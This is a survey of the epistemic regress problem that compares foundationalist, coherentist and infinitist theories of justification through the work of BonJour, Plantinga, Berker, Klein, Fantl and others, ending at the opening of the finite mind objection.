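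**Seemings.** Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism is much more permissive. If something seems true to a person who has no reason to doubt it, they have at least some justification for believing it. It seems to someone that there is a cat on their lap, that they had fish for dinner last night, that pleasure is good and that 2 + 3 = 5, and all of these beliefs can be basic. James Pryor defends a similar view about perception, called dogmatism. In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (2000), he concedes to the sceptic that further evidence can always defeat perceptual justification.

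A seeming is different from a belief or an inclination to believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. Someone may also be inclined to believe something because they want it to be true, even though it doesn't seem true to them. Phenomenal conservatives can therefore deny that wishful thinking justifies beliefs, but they have more difficulty with wishes and fears that change how things seem. Suppose Jill fears that Jack is angry with her, and her fear makes him look angry when she sees him. Phenomenal conservatism implies that she has some justification for thinking he is angry, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Huemer accepts it because she cannot tell where the appearance came from.

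**Reliable processes.** Alvin Goldman's reliabilism bases justification on how a person forms a belief rather than on how things seem to them. A belief is basic if it comes from a process that takes no other beliefs as input and produces mostly true beliefs, provided the person has no reason for doubt. Perception is the standard example. Memory is harder to classify because remembering a conclusion usually starts from a belief the person already had, even though it involves no inference.

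On Goldman's view, a belief about any subject can be basic, depending on which processes are reliable. Alvin Plantinga similarly argues that belief in God can be basic if it is produced in the right way. BonJour objected with the case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no idea that he is one. Norman suddenly believes, correctly, that the President is in New York. His belief seems unjustified, though it meets Goldman's conditions. Jack Lyons responds that only beliefs produced by a perceptual system can be basic. He thinks intuitions change if Norman belongs to an alien species that has evolved organs for clairvoyance.

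**Any belief at all.** According to doxastic conservatism, which Roderick Chisholm once defended, merely believing something gives a person justification for it unless they have reason to reject or distrust it. Of the foundationalist views, this one counts the most beliefs as basic and comes closest to letting a chain of justification end with any belief. Richard Foley's counterexample is someone who comes to believe, with no evidence either way, that the number of grains of sand on a beach is even. Doxastic conservatives have to say that this belief is justified.

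Each of these groups accepts more than the one before, but only roughly. If Norman has no seeming, a reliabilist counts his belief as basic and a phenomenal conservative does not. The disagreement is reversed for a person whom a demon deceives with experiences exactly like ours. Things seem the same to this victim as to us, so a phenomenal conservative counts the victim's perceptual beliefs as justified, while a simple reliabilist must say they are not.

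### Elimination, examples and definition

If the regress argument succeeds, it supports both Minimality and Exclusivity, at least for human beings. Howard-Snyder admits that a god who could hold infinitely many beliefs of the right kind might have justified beliefs without foundations. The argument does not help decide whether acquaintance, seemings or reliable processes justify basic beliefs.

Pryor thinks that the best argument that some beliefs are justified without other beliefs comes from examples, since it does not depend on ruling out the alternatives. A person may believe that they are tired, that they have a headache, that they intend to get a glass of water, or that black is not white, and in each case their justification does not seem to come through some other claim. Fumerton imagines asking someone who has just stubbed their toe what evidence they have for believing that they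 are in pain. That question is bizarre, but it makes sense to ask how they know that another person is in pain.

Someone could object that the person makes an inference without noticing it. Howard-Snyder describes believing that he feels achy and hungry after hiking thirty-one miles with a heavy pack. Perhaps he inferred this from watching himself rummage in the pack for ibuprofen and a Snickers bar. He admits that nobody can rule this out, but he thinks we should go by how things seem until we have some reason not to. His reply is fair, since the hidden inference is usually less believable than the belief it is supposed to justify.

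Examples support only Minimality. Even if the belief about the headache is basic, a scientific theory might still get its justification from the way its parts fit together. Smithies argues that if the regress sometimes ends in basic beliefs, it is simpler to suppose that it always does. This is a modest consideration, and it will not persuade anyone who has independent reasons for a mixed theory.

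Fumerton suspects that a third argument, from the concept of justification, may be stronger than the regress argument. If we say that a belief is justified by inference when a person legitimately infers it from other beliefs they justifiably hold, we use the idea of justified belief to explain itself. He compares this to explaining what a descendant is, where we start with a person's children, then add their children's children, and so on. He thinks we similarly have to start with beliefs that are justified without inference, then add whatever people can legitimately infer from them.

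This gives the smallest set in the worked example, but larger sets followed the same rule. Infinitists and linear coherentists can deny that "justified" works like "descendant", and Fumerton's comparison gives them no independent reason to accept that it does.

### How justification passes to other beliefs

Foundationalists also need an account of inference. If basic beliefs are only about the believer's own experiences, deduction will not lead from them to the outside world, because it only draws out what the premises already contain. Induction goes beyond its premises. Poston imagines someone who finds a small "k" on each of a hundred widgets from one factory and concludes that all the factory's widgets have it. Many foundationalists also accept inference to the best explanation, as when people hear scratching in the wall, notice that cheese has disappeared, and conclude that there are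 mice. Fumerton doubts that this is a separate kind of inference. He argues that someone who sees footprints on a beach and infers that a person walked there is relying on the belief that people make the vast majority of footprints.

Basic beliefs must also be strong enough to serve as premises. Modest foundationalists, following Alston, say that they can be, even though they may be false. Someone who looks at her hands is justified in believing that she has hands, though one might conceivably be a prosthesis. Weak foundationalists think that basic beliefs need support from coherence before they can serve as premises. James Van Cleve objects that coherence does not help until a person already has some stronger justification, because one memory makes another more probable only given a generalisation that connects them, and people depend on memory for their generalisations.

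Fumerton defends the stricter requirement that, to infer a conclusion P from evidence E, a person must be justified in believing both E and that E makes P probable. Besides the palm reader, the Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who believes that Fred will die soon because he has drunk hemlock, but has only a hunch that hemlock is deadly. The hunch is correct, yet the belief about Fred seems unjustified.

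Huemer (2002) rejects the principle in *Fumerton's Principle of Inferential Justification*. He sides with the critics who think it confuses two levels of justification, and adds that it leads to scepticism. He proposes instead that E must in fact make P probable, whether or not the person has any view about it. This handles the palm reader case, since short lifelines do not make early death probable. Whether it handles the hemlock case depends on what "makes probable" means. If it refers to how often people who drink hemlock die, Huemer's condition is met and the belief about Fred should be justified. If it refers to a logical relation between the two claims, drinking hemlock does not by itself make death probable. The belief that hemlock is poisonous is then a missing premise, and even Fumerton's critics agree that premises need justification.

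The worry about scepticism is old. In Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid: that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. Achilles says the Tortoise must then accept that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise refuses until Achilles writes down another premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. It accepts this premise too, but then requires another, that if all three are true then the conclusion is true. Months later Achilles is still writing down premises.

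The dialogue suggests that adding premises cannot replace drawing the conclusion. *Carroll's Regress Times Three* (2023) traces such regresses to confusing a standard that a good argument must meet with part of the argument's content. In *What the Internalist Should Say to the Tortoise*, Fumerton (2015) addresses critics who think his principle repeats Achilles's mistake, and presents the principle as a condition on *idealized* inferential justification.

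Fumerton's principle can avoid this mistake, because it can require a person to be justified in believing that E makes P probable without requiring them to use that belief as a premise. The regress also ends if some beliefs about what makes what probable are basic. This is easy to accept for simple logical steps. For induction, a foundationalist would have to say that people can know, without inference and independently of experience, that certain evidence makes a conclusion probable without entailing it. Russell took this possibility seriously, but few philosophers find it attractive. Without such knowledge, the principle seems to leave most ordinary beliefs unjustified.

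A weaker principle would require only some awareness of the connection, not necessarily a belief. Even this may be too much. Siegel argues in *Inference without Reckoning* that people regularly draw inferences without representing what they are responding to or why. If she is right, an account that requires this awareness fits careful reasoning better than most of the reasoning people do.

### The charge that the stopping points are arbitrary

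The infinitist Peter Klein objects that foundationalism "advocates accepting an arbitrary reason at the base" (quoted in *On Peter Klein's Concept of Arbitrariness*). Howard-Snyder presents the objection as a dilemma in *Foundationalism and Arbitrariness* (2005). If something makes basic beliefs likely to be true, they depend on it and so are not basic. If nothing does, they are arbitrary.

The usual reply is that a basic belief can have a ground without resting on another belief. Someone's belief that they have a headache is not arbitrary, because the headache itself counts in favour of it. Similarly, if perception is reliable, that reliability makes perceptual beliefs likely to be true, and a child who has never thought about reliability can still hold them with justification. The dilemma works only if a reason why a belief is likely to be true has to be a further belief from which the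 person infers it.

Coherentists have revived the objection in a modified form. Howard-Snyder's *Response to "Beliefs Are Justified by Coherence"* criticizes a principle that Kevin McCain and Ted Poston adapt from Klein: a belief is justified only because some good reason for it is available to the person. This principle does not exclude basic beliefs, because the good reason might be an experience. Even if the reason had to be another belief, more argument would be needed to exclude basic beliefs. Against a similar argument of BonJour's, Howard-Snyder points out that a person might have to have an argument for a belief without the belief owing its justification to that argument. Similarly, nobody could have a justified belief unless two and two made four, but a belief about the weather does not owe its justification to that fact.

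The reply's strength depends on which kind of foundationalist gives it. It works well for beliefs about headaches. But the person with the belief about grains of sand can point to no ground except the belief itself, so doxastic conservatives seem open to Klein's charge.

Perceptual beliefs are harder to judge. A disk can look red because of the lighting, so a critic will say that someone who believes it is red just because it looks red also needs a reason to think that the lighting is normal. BonJour made a general version of this demand before he became a foundationalist. He argued that, whatever feature is supposed to justify basic beliefs, the believer must be justified in thinking that the belief has this feature and that beliefs with it are likely to be true, so the belief is not basic after all. But the same demand undermines coherentism, which he was defending at the time, because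 a believer would first have to be justified in thinking that their beliefs cohere and that coherent beliefs are likely to be true. Foundationalists who say that a good ground is enough, whether or not the believer can show that it is good, are rejecting a demand that no theory of justification could easily meet.

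## Coherentism: beliefs that justify one another

Coherentists deny that justified beliefs rest on basic beliefs, and they often picture beliefs as parts that hold one another in place. Otto Neurath compared a person's beliefs to a ship that the crew must repair at sea, and W. V. Quine compared them to a web. Some philosophers have also held that *truth* is coherence with some set of claims, but most coherentists about justification reject that theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* points out that "I am a coffee cup" coheres with "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces".

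Some coherentists claim only that a belief must belong to a coherent system to be justified. Others claim that belonging to such a system is enough, and strong coherentists claim both. Few epistemologists now accept any of these views, although many moral philosophers accept a coherentist account of how moral beliefs are justified.

### Round a loop or across a system

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, it is very hard to find anyone who defends linear coherentism, the view that justification can pass round a loop of beliefs.

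Alvin Plantinga argues in *Coherentism* that a circle of beliefs can't supply its own warrant, the quality that turns true belief into knowledge. His argument also works for justification. Suppose that each belief in a circle gets all its warrant from the next one. The first gets all its warrant from the second, the second from the third, and so on round the circle, so the first gets all its warrant from itself. But a belief that gets all its warrant from itself has none. Someone who believes that their dog is an alien gains no warrant by basing that belief on itself. Two beliefs that rest only on each other have no warrant either, and adding more beliefs to the circle doesn't help.

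Linear coherentists can answer only by denying that inference merely passes justification from one belief to another, a claim that a later section examines. Berker adds that, on their view, the fact that a belief is justified would help to explain itself, which most metaphysicians think no fact can do.

Holistic coherentists avoid both problems because they deny that justification passes between beliefs. The best-known version is in BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5* (Hauptli, 2013) sets out his account in four stages: the person can infer the belief from other beliefs they hold, their whole system of beliefs is coherent, the system is therefore justified, and the belief is justified because it belongs to the system. BonJour thought that people notice only the first stage because everyday arguments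 take the rest of the system for granted. If someone says that the bank is closed because it is Sunday, the conversation usually stops there, so justification seems to run in a line from one belief to the next.

Norton (2020), in *Coherentism and the Material Theory of Induction*, objects that the circles remain, because the beliefs in the system still depend on one another. Holists can agree, since they see nothing wrong with mutual support. Plantinga himself allows that two claims can support each other. For example, special relativity predicts that fast-moving particles called muons will take longer to decay, and observations of muons decaying support special relativity. He objects only to believing each claim solely on the basis of the other. On his reading, holists don't recommend this. They hold that a belief gets warrant directly from coherence, which in his view makes them unusual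 foundationalists. A later section discusses that charge.

Holists also disagree about how large the system is. BonJour included everything a person believes. In that case, a contradiction in someone's views about set theory could make them unjustified in believing that they are in pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests smaller systems, perhaps made up of beliefs that depend on one another in the person's thinking.

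### BonJour's version

Beliefs can be consistent without being coherent. Someone may believe that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday, but none of these beliefs gives any support to the others. Plantinga's *BonJourian Coherentism* lists BonJour's five conditions:

1. A system of beliefs is coherent only if it is logically consistent.
2. It is more coherent the more *probabilistically* consistent it is. For example, believing something while also believing that it is extremely improbable makes a system less coherent.
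3. Inferential connections between the beliefs make it more coherent, in proportion to their number and strength.
4. It is less coherent if it divides into parts with few connections between them.
5. Unexplained anomalies make it less coherent.

The first condition alone is very demanding. Hauptli quotes an estimate that testing 138 independent claims for consistency with a truth table would take twenty billion years, even for a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. The philosopher Robert Fogelin objected that everyone probably has some inconsistent beliefs, in which case nobody's system is coherent.

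The other conditions come in degrees, and BonJour did not say how to weigh them against one another. Even if he had, they would yield one score for the whole system, although some beliefs in a system are better justified than others. Norton illustrates this with quantum mechanics. The theory accounts extremely well for the light that different elements give off, but physicists still disagree about what happens when someone makes a measurement. A single score for the theory would not show this difference. BonJour admitted that the work of defining coherence "has scarcely been begun".

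Laurence BonJour required people to have some grasp of their own system of beliefs, since otherwise its coherence would give them no reason to believe anything. Nobody can survey everything they believe, so he proposed a "Doxastic Presumption", which holds that anyone who asks whether their beliefs are justified must already take their picture of those beliefs to be roughly correct. Michael Williams objected that this comes close to giving beliefs about one's own beliefs some independent credibility, as a foundationalist would.

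BonJour also had to explain how people learn anything by looking. In the *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, Hauptli (2013) describes BonJour's example of a person who sees a red book on the desk. The person does not infer that it is there. The belief simply occurs to them, which makes it what BonJour called a *cognitively spontaneous* belief. But they can still justify it by an argument from other things they believe:

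1. I have a spontaneous visual belief of a certain kind, that there is a red book on the desk.
2. The conditions are of a certain kind.
3. Spontaneous beliefs of that kind, in those conditions, are very likely to be true.
4. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

Someone who takes a distant figure for a friend cannot argue this way, because the conditions for observation are poor. The belief about the book originates outside the system of beliefs but is justified by other beliefs within it.

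BonJour turned this idea into a condition on the whole system, the *Observation Requirement*. The system must contain laws according to which a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs are highly reliable. It must also stay coherent and fairly stable over a long period. He argued that the best explanation of a system that meets these conditions is that it is roughly true and that the things it describes cause the spontaneous beliefs. To defend this, he had to say that, independently of all experience, the system is more likely to be roughly true than to be a set of coherent falsehoods fed to someone by a demon. He admitted that, by the same measure, its being roughly true was itself "highly unlikely".

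He later gave up the theory. In 1999 he called coherentism "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless" (quoted in Norton). He had come to think that the Observation Requirement could not serve its purpose, for reasons discussed below under the objection from isolation.

### Berker's two triads

Berker agrees that BonJour's list is too vague and suggests defining coherence by the pattern of support among a person's beliefs. He first compares two small patterns. In a *circular triad*, each of three beliefs fully supports the next on its own. In an *entwined triad*, such as the three beliefs about Ann, Bob and Cal at the party, any two beliefs together support the third.

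Many people immediately feel that a circular triad can't justify anything. Berker agrees, and supports this reaction by adapting an argument from Andrew Cling. Suppose that whenever one claim supports another, the denial of the second supports the denial of the first. Then for every circular triad there is another made up of the denials of its members, with the support running in the opposite direction. If the first triad justifies its members, the second justifies their denials. But whatever justifies a set of claims ought to distinguish them from their denials.

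For example, someone might believe that the number of stars is even, that it is divisible by two, and that its last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Each belief entails the next, and the last entails the first. Someone else might believe that the number is odd, that it is not divisible by two, and that its last digit is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. These beliefs support one another in the same way, so if mutual support justifies the first person's beliefs, it justifies the second person's too.

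The supposition about denials always holds when one claim entails another, but it can fail when one claim only makes another probable. Being French makes it probable that a person does not sit in the French parliament, but sitting in the French parliament doesn't make it probable that a person is not French. So the argument is conclusive only against circles of strict entailment, although Plantinga's argument about passing warrant round a circle also applies to circles of probable support.

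The argument does not carry over to entwined triads. If P and Q together support R, it doesn't follow that the denial of R supports the denials of both P and Q. In the party example, suppose Ann and Bob did not both come, and Bob and Cal did not both come. It does not follow that Cal and Ann did not both come, because they may have come without Bob. So the denials of the three beliefs are not an entwined triad.

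The point holds for strict entailment in general. Suppose that any two of three claims entail the third, and that any two of their denials entail the third denial. Then it is impossible for exactly two or exactly one of the claims to be true. They must be all true or all false, so each entails the others on its own, as in the example about the stars. Cling's argument therefore cannot apply to an entwined triad in which each belief needs a partner to support the third.

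### A definition of coherence and a counterexample

Berker uses the contrast between the triads to build a trial definition in two parts, C1 and C2. Under C1, a set of beliefs, which may also include experiences, is coherent when each belief in it helps to support every other. More exactly, for any two beliefs in the set, the first must fully support the second when combined with at least one other member, and every supporter must contribute. Under C2, a belief is justified when it belongs to some coherent set.

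C1 includes the condition about idle supporters because a valid proof stays valid when an irrelevant premise is added. Without that condition, a circular triad would satisfy C1. The belief that the number of stars is even entails that it is divisible by two, and still does when we add the belief about its last digit. The added belief is idle, so C1 excludes the circular triad and admits the entwined one.

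C2 is too strict for beliefs that support nothing else, like the obscure consequence of a theory. Berker therefore revises it so that a belief is justified if members of a coherent set fully support it.

The definition is also too generous, and this problem is much harder to repair. Suppose someone believes "P and Q", "Q and R" and "R and P", where P, Q and R are any three unrelated claims. Any two of these beliefs together entail the third, but no single one entails another, so C1 makes them coherent and C2 makes them justified. In Berker's example, P is that the believer will live for ever, Q is that there are infinitely many primes, and R is that the believer's son's favourite colour is red. It would be absurd if someone could justify "I will live for ever, and there are infinitely many primes" by adding the other two conjunctions. The revised C2 gives an even worse result, because it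 also justifies the belief that one will live for ever, which follows from the first conjunction.

Berker accepts the counterexample and concludes that entwined triads are not always coherent. On his view, the best repair is to let beliefs count against one another as well as support one another. Most people know a great deal that counts against their living for ever, and C1 and C2 leave all of it out. BonJour's conditions handle this case better, since a belief in one's own immortality would be an anomaly in most people's systems, but they don't specify how much an anomaly matters. Berker's method is more exact, but so far it has not produced an acceptable definition.

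### The isolation objection

Coherence is a relation among a person's beliefs, so the beliefs could be perfectly coherent and have no connection to what the person sees and hears. This is the isolation objection, which BonJour called the input objection.

Plantinga imagines a climber, Ric, sitting on a ledge in the Grand Tetons. Ric believes that Cascade Canyon is down to his left and that a hawk is circling 200 feet below him, and his beliefs are coherent. Then a burst of cosmic radiation fixes his beliefs so that they no longer respond to his experience. His partner gets him down and, as a desperate remedy, takes him to a performance of *La Traviata*. Ric hears the music as everyone else does but still believes that he is on the ledge watching the hawk. His beliefs are the same as before, so they are just as coherent, but they now have little or no warrant.

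A coherentist might answer that Ric's beliefs are still justified and that he lacks knowledge only because of bad luck. Plantinga allows that Ric may not be violating any intellectual duty. But unlike someone whom a demon deceives with false experiences, Ric has accurate experiences of being at the opera. If justification depends at all on responding to evidence, Ric's beliefs are not justified.

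BonJour hoped that the Observation Requirement would exclude such cases. His conditions might eventually exclude Ric, because Ric's view of the world implies that the hawk will fly off and that night will fall. But they would not exclude someone whose beliefs, whatever was happening around that person, developed as coherently as the plot of a good novel and included reports of new observations.

*Coherentism Discomposed* finds the observation requirement ambiguous. It could mean that the system only has to represent itself as receiving observations, which is compatible with coherentism but doesn't guarantee any contact with the world. Or it could mean that the person must actually receive observations, which guarantees that contact, but then something other than coherence provides part of the justification.

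In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) accepted this criticism. He had assumed that a person could tell whether spontaneous beliefs were occurring, but this requires direct awareness of one's own mind, which a coherentist cannot appeal to. If the person has only further beliefs about their spontaneous beliefs, coherence is again the only test. He concluded that a coherentist can offer apparent input from the world but cannot guarantee that it is genuine.

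Other coherentists include experiences among the things that have to cohere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts this as coherentism, as long as an experience gives a belief no justification without the rest of the system. Berker describes one such pattern, the *entwined sextet*, made up of three beliefs and three experiences, in which any two of the beliefs, together with one of the experiences, support the third belief. A later section discusses whether experiences can support beliefs in this way.

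Allowing experiences into coherent sets does not solve Ric's case, though. C2 requires only that a belief belong to *some* coherent set, and Ric's beliefs about the ledge can form one that leaves out his experience of the music. Berker recognises this gap. To close it, a coherentist must require people to take account of their experiences and must explain how an experience can count against a belief.

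### Many coherent systems

If coherence is enough for justification, two people with incompatible but equally coherent systems are equally justified. BonJour pointed out that such systems are harder to construct than they seem. Replacing every belief in a system with its denial may give a consistent set, but it will usually destroy the connections that made the system coherent. He also counted only systems that people actually hold, so a merely possible rival is not an objection to his view.

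Disagreement between two such people is not obviously a problem. Someone who has seen different evidence may be justified in believing the opposite of what we believe, as foundationalists also accept. Berker agrees with Richard Feldman that coherentists should not worry much about this version of the objection. The difficulty is greater when a single person could adopt either system. Without some input from experience, coherence gives them no reason to choose one over the other, and they can leave any contrary experience out of both.

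In reply, BonJour said that an arbitrary system would not stay coherent once someone tried to live by it, because the spontaneous beliefs it predicted would not occur. He later saw that this reply depends on the same illegitimate awareness of one's own beliefs as his Observation Requirement, so the same objection applies. Norton thinks that in science evidence eventually decides between rival systems. If no evidence could ever separate two theories, that is a reason to think they make the same claims about the physical world. This is plausible for mature sciences, but a strict coherentist can't use it, because the evidence comes from outside the system.

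If many incompatible systems are equally coherent, coherence is a poor guide to truth, because the systems can't all be true. This is a further problem for theorists who think that justification must make truth more likely. Berker rejects that requirement, writing that "Truth-conduciveness is the wrong thing to be looking for" in a theory of justification. On this view, coherence is a standard in its own right, and BonJour was never fully a coherentist because he valued coherence as a means to truth. This answers the worry about truth, but anyone who agrees with Alston that justification is to be evaluated by the aim of having true beliefs will think it gives up too much. It also doesn't help someone decide between two coherent systems.

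### Demski's defence of circularity

In *Circular Reasoning*, Demski argues that coherence is a condition of rationality, but accepts that it excludes some systems of beliefs without picking out the correct one. On this view, coherent positions are not all equally true or good, but each is justified from its own point of view.

Demski starts from the point that a circular argument is valid, since any claim implies itself. Its flaw is that it won't convince anyone who doubts the conclusion. In Demski's example, a man called Bob holds circular beliefs about God and the Bible. If Bob is only reporting why he believes these things, his friend Alice is wrong to object that he is reasoning in a circle, and should question his premises instead. Demski distinguishes the history of a belief from the reasons a person now endorses for it. Bob can't have come to hold each belief because he already held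 the other, but he might still regard each as a good reason for the other.

Demski even thinks that a circular argument can be slight evidence for its conclusion. A system of beliefs may contradict itself, as it would if Bob's Bible claimed to be the work of a deceitful God. Finding a contradiction would lower our confidence in the system, so looking for one and not finding it should raise our confidence a little. Suppose we think a story has a 10 per cent chance of being true and a 20 per cent chance of containing a contradiction we would notice if we worked through it. If we work through it and find none, the chance that it is true rises to 10 in 80, or 12.5 per cent.

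This is a sound argument, but the support comes from passing a test, not from the circle. Demski concedes that checking any other path through the system that might have revealed a contradiction would support it just as well. Going round the same circle again adds no support, because we already know it doesn't contain that contradiction. Demski also warns against counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the people in a line count themselves by each adding one to a number and passing it on. If the line is really a loop and nobody stops, people count themselves again and the total is too high. Likewise, Bob's confidence in God may properly raise his confidence in the Bible, but he can't then use that increase to become still more confident in God.

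Demski has a more general reason for accepting circles. Any supposed foundation can be questioned, and we defend it with the same kind of reasons we give for anything else. That leaves circles and endless chains, and Demski thinks that in practice the reasons go in circles. A foundationalist who commented on the essay objected that foundationalists look for beliefs or appearances that seem not to need justification, and that a principle can be foundational even if people have to do some work to understand it before it seems obvious. The objection is fair, because a belief that can be questioned does not necessarily need support from other beliefs.

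## Infinitism: reasons without end

Infinitists agree with Demski that people can question any supposed foundation, but they think reasons continue forever instead of going in circles. Hume dismissed this view, saying that we cannot go on giving reasons "in infinitum". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought no argument was needed. Peter Klein revived the view in a series of articles that began in 1998.

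### Klein's two principles

Under Klein's Principle of Avoiding Circularity, a belief cannot be among the reasons that support it. Someone who asks why the bank is closed learns nothing from an answer that assumes it is closed. His Principle of Avoiding Arbitrariness requires that a person who has a justification for a claim also have a reason available for it, a reason available for that reason, and so on. Together, the principles rule out loops and stopping points, so every justified claim must have an endless series of different reasons behind it.

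Foundationalists reject the Principle of Avoiding Arbitrariness. Klein defends it with an imaginary conversation between Fred, a foundationalist, and Doris, who doubts him. Steup retells the conversation in *Benign Infinity* using a missing cookie. Fred believes the dog ate his cookie because the dog is on the couch, it looks guilty and the plate is empty. Doris asks why he believes the dog is on the couch. He says he can see it there, and that this belief needs no support from other beliefs. She asks whether beliefs based on seeing something clearly are likely to be true. If Fred says no, or that he has no idea, it is arbitrary for him to stop there. If he says yes, he has given a further reason, so the series continues.

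In *Infinitism*, Klein also imagines a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who thinks that any belief formed on a Wednesday is basic. Nobody holds this view, because there is no reason to think that Wednesday's beliefs are better than Friday's. Klein concludes that foundationalists choose features such as clear perception because they think these features make a belief likely to be true, and that this is a reason like any other. He argues that holistic coherentists likewise need a reason to think that beliefs in a coherent system are likely to be true.

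### Available reasons

Klein requires only that an endless series of reasons be available, not that anyone have the whole series in mind. *On Peter Klein's Concept of Arbitrariness* explains his two conditions for availability.

A reason must be good enough in itself. The belief that all fish have fins follows from the claim that all fish wear army boots and that anything wearing army boots has fins, but that claim is no reason to hold the belief. One way to exclude such cases is to require that the reason be fairly probable and make the belief fairly probable too. Klein calls such a reason *objectively* available.

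The reason must also be within the person's reach, or *subjectively* available. Otherwise, a hunch would be justified whenever anyone had good evidence for it. Klein first said that the reason must connect properly with what the person already believes. Later he said that there must be a credible way for the person to come to believe the reason, given how they currently form beliefs. The person in the bank example may never have asked why phones are usually right about dates, but they could recall that theirs has never made them miss an appointment.

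These conditions concern propositional justification, which a person can have without holding the belief. For the belief itself to be justified, which is called doxastic justification, Klein requires the person to have given enough of the reasons in the series. *Propositional Justification and Infinitism* (2017) points out that no theory of propositional justification implies a theory of doxastic justification. Someone could therefore accept Klein's endless series but disagree with him about what a believer has to do.

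### Provisional justification

On Klein's account, a reason can help justify a belief before the person has given any reason for that reason. The justification is provisional, and it grows as the person gives more reasons. Klein (2005), in *Infinitism's Take on Justification, Knowledge, Certainty and Skepticism*, compares this to gaining a reputation for honesty, which people build gradually, starting with none.

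Klein describes two people who believe that a woman called Dunnit is a murderer. Both cite her fingerprints on the gun, her motive and her opportunity. One has investigated the case and can explain how she knows each of these things. The other has no idea where he got this information, perhaps because he has forgotten. Klein thinks the second person's belief is partly justified, since all the reasons he has point to Dunnit, but only the investigator can justify hers further.

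How many reasons a person has to give depends on the situation. Someone who says a tree is an oak because of its leaves and bark has usually said enough. If a botanist asks whether they are good at recognising leaf patterns, they need to say more. Klein thinks that a further question can be frivolous when the answer would add very little justification, but he admits that he has not worked out what counts as "enough".

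Provisional justification has an awkward consequence. A man might believe, without any reason, that aliens have abducted everyone over six feet tall, and cite this belief as his reason for thinking that aliens have abducted him. Klein's answer to a similar case suggests that the man would gain some justification, though his belief that he was abducted would still fall short of knowledge because the reason behind it did not come from a reliable source. Critics will say that he gains none. The disagreement depends on whether reasoning can create justification or only pass it on, which a later section examines.

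Klein also treats justifying a belief as something people do, although most people never defend their belief that there is milk on the table. He replies that he is describing only the kind of justification that belongs to the most valuable sort of knowledge. A belief may have other merits, such as coming from a reliable process, but he compares a person with no reason to think such a belief true to someone who has inherited money without knowing it. This narrower aim makes his theory easier to defend but reduces its conflict with foundationalism, since foundationalists may be describing a different merit.

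### Whether basic beliefs are arbitrary

Foundationalists usually reply that an experience can be a good ground. They can also argue, with Steup, that Fred in Klein's conversation may have had no beliefs about whether clear vision is reliable before Doris asked her question. He needed only evidence from which he could answer her, such as his memories of having seen things correctly. His belief about the dog could then be basic without being arbitrary.

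Steup thinks Fred needs this evidence. If Steup is right, Klein's conversation counts against Huemer and Pryor, who hold that the way things look can be enough to justify a belief, but not against foundationalism in general.

Steup continues the conversation. Fred says he remembers that his eyesight is reliable, and Doris asks how he knows that his memory is. He says he remembers that too, and if she asks again, he can only repeat himself. They could in principle go on forever, but after a few rounds neither would learn anything. Steup calls this an infinite regress of giving arguments, and accepts it. Klein needs more than this, because his principles require a *different* reason each time.

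*On Peter Klein's Concept of Arbitrariness* questions whether a belief is arbitrary just when no reason for it is available. Suppose someone guesses that Helena is the capital of Montana, with an almanac on the shelf that would confirm it. A good reason is available, but the belief is still arbitrary because it is a guess. Someone else learned this from the almanac years ago but has forgotten the source. They can't give a reason, but their belief is much better than a guess. Philosophers disagree about whether it is justified, so Klein cannot assume that a belief is defective whenever the person has no further reason to offer.

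### Fantl's argument from degrees

Jeremy Fantl argues for infinitism without relying on the regress. People can be more or less justified in believing something, and Fantl thinks justification can also, in principle, be complete, meaning that nothing could increase it. He holds that a theory of justification should explain both.

Infinitists can say that, other things being equal, a longer series of reasons gives a person more justification. A person would be completely justified in believing a claim if they had an endless series of reasons to meet every possible challenge to the claim, to each reason for it, and to each step between them. Nobody has that many reasons, so on Fantl's view nobody is completely justified in believing anything.

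Fantl argues that foundationalists can't explain both how justification comes in degrees and how it can be complete. Some say that a basic claim such as "I am thinking" justifies itself by being true. But truth doesn't come in degrees, so it can't explain why some basic claims are better justified than others. Others appeal to a feature that does come in degrees, such as reliability. They would have to say that justification is complete when the basic belief comes from a perfectly reliable source. But someone who then learned that the source was perfectly reliable would be even better justified, so their original justification was not complete.

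Turri, in *Foundationalism for Modest Infinitists*, offers four replies. The first two defend foundationalists who appeal to truth:

- Truth itself may come in degrees, as it does in fuzzy logic.
- The truth of a basic claim may give enough justification for knowledge, and greater awareness of its truth may give more.

The other two defend foundationalists who appeal to a feature such as reliability:

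- How confident a person is differs from how easily they could lose that confidence. Learning that a source is perfectly reliable may justify them in holding a belief more firmly, even if they were already justified in being fully confident.
- A person may have several reasons, each of which would be enough alone. Justification would be complete if there were infinitely many of them.

The last and simplest reply is that complete justification would take infinitely many reasons, but these could belong to separate short chains, each ending in a basic belief. Turri also doubts that complete justification is out of reach, since he seems to be completely justified in believing that he exists.

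Fantl's argument supports the modest claim that further reasons can always make a belief better justified, but it doesn't show that a short chain of reasons is not enough for justification. A foundationalist can accept the modest claim, since the person who hears a baby crying is better justified if an informant reports it too. Klein himself notes that coherentists can also accept it, because a coherent system can always grow.

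Klein argues that foundationalists have the opposite difficulty with the length of a chain of reasons. If each step from a basic belief is uncertain, a conclusion becomes less secure as steps are added. If each step independently has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that seven steps are all sound is below half. But the steps in an infinite series can be uncertain too, so infinitists also need to explain why a longer series makes a belief more secure.

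### The finite mind objection

Aristotle objected that nobody can go through an infinite series of reasons, and modern critics add that nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs. Klein replies that a person needs only to give enough of the reasons and have the rest available.

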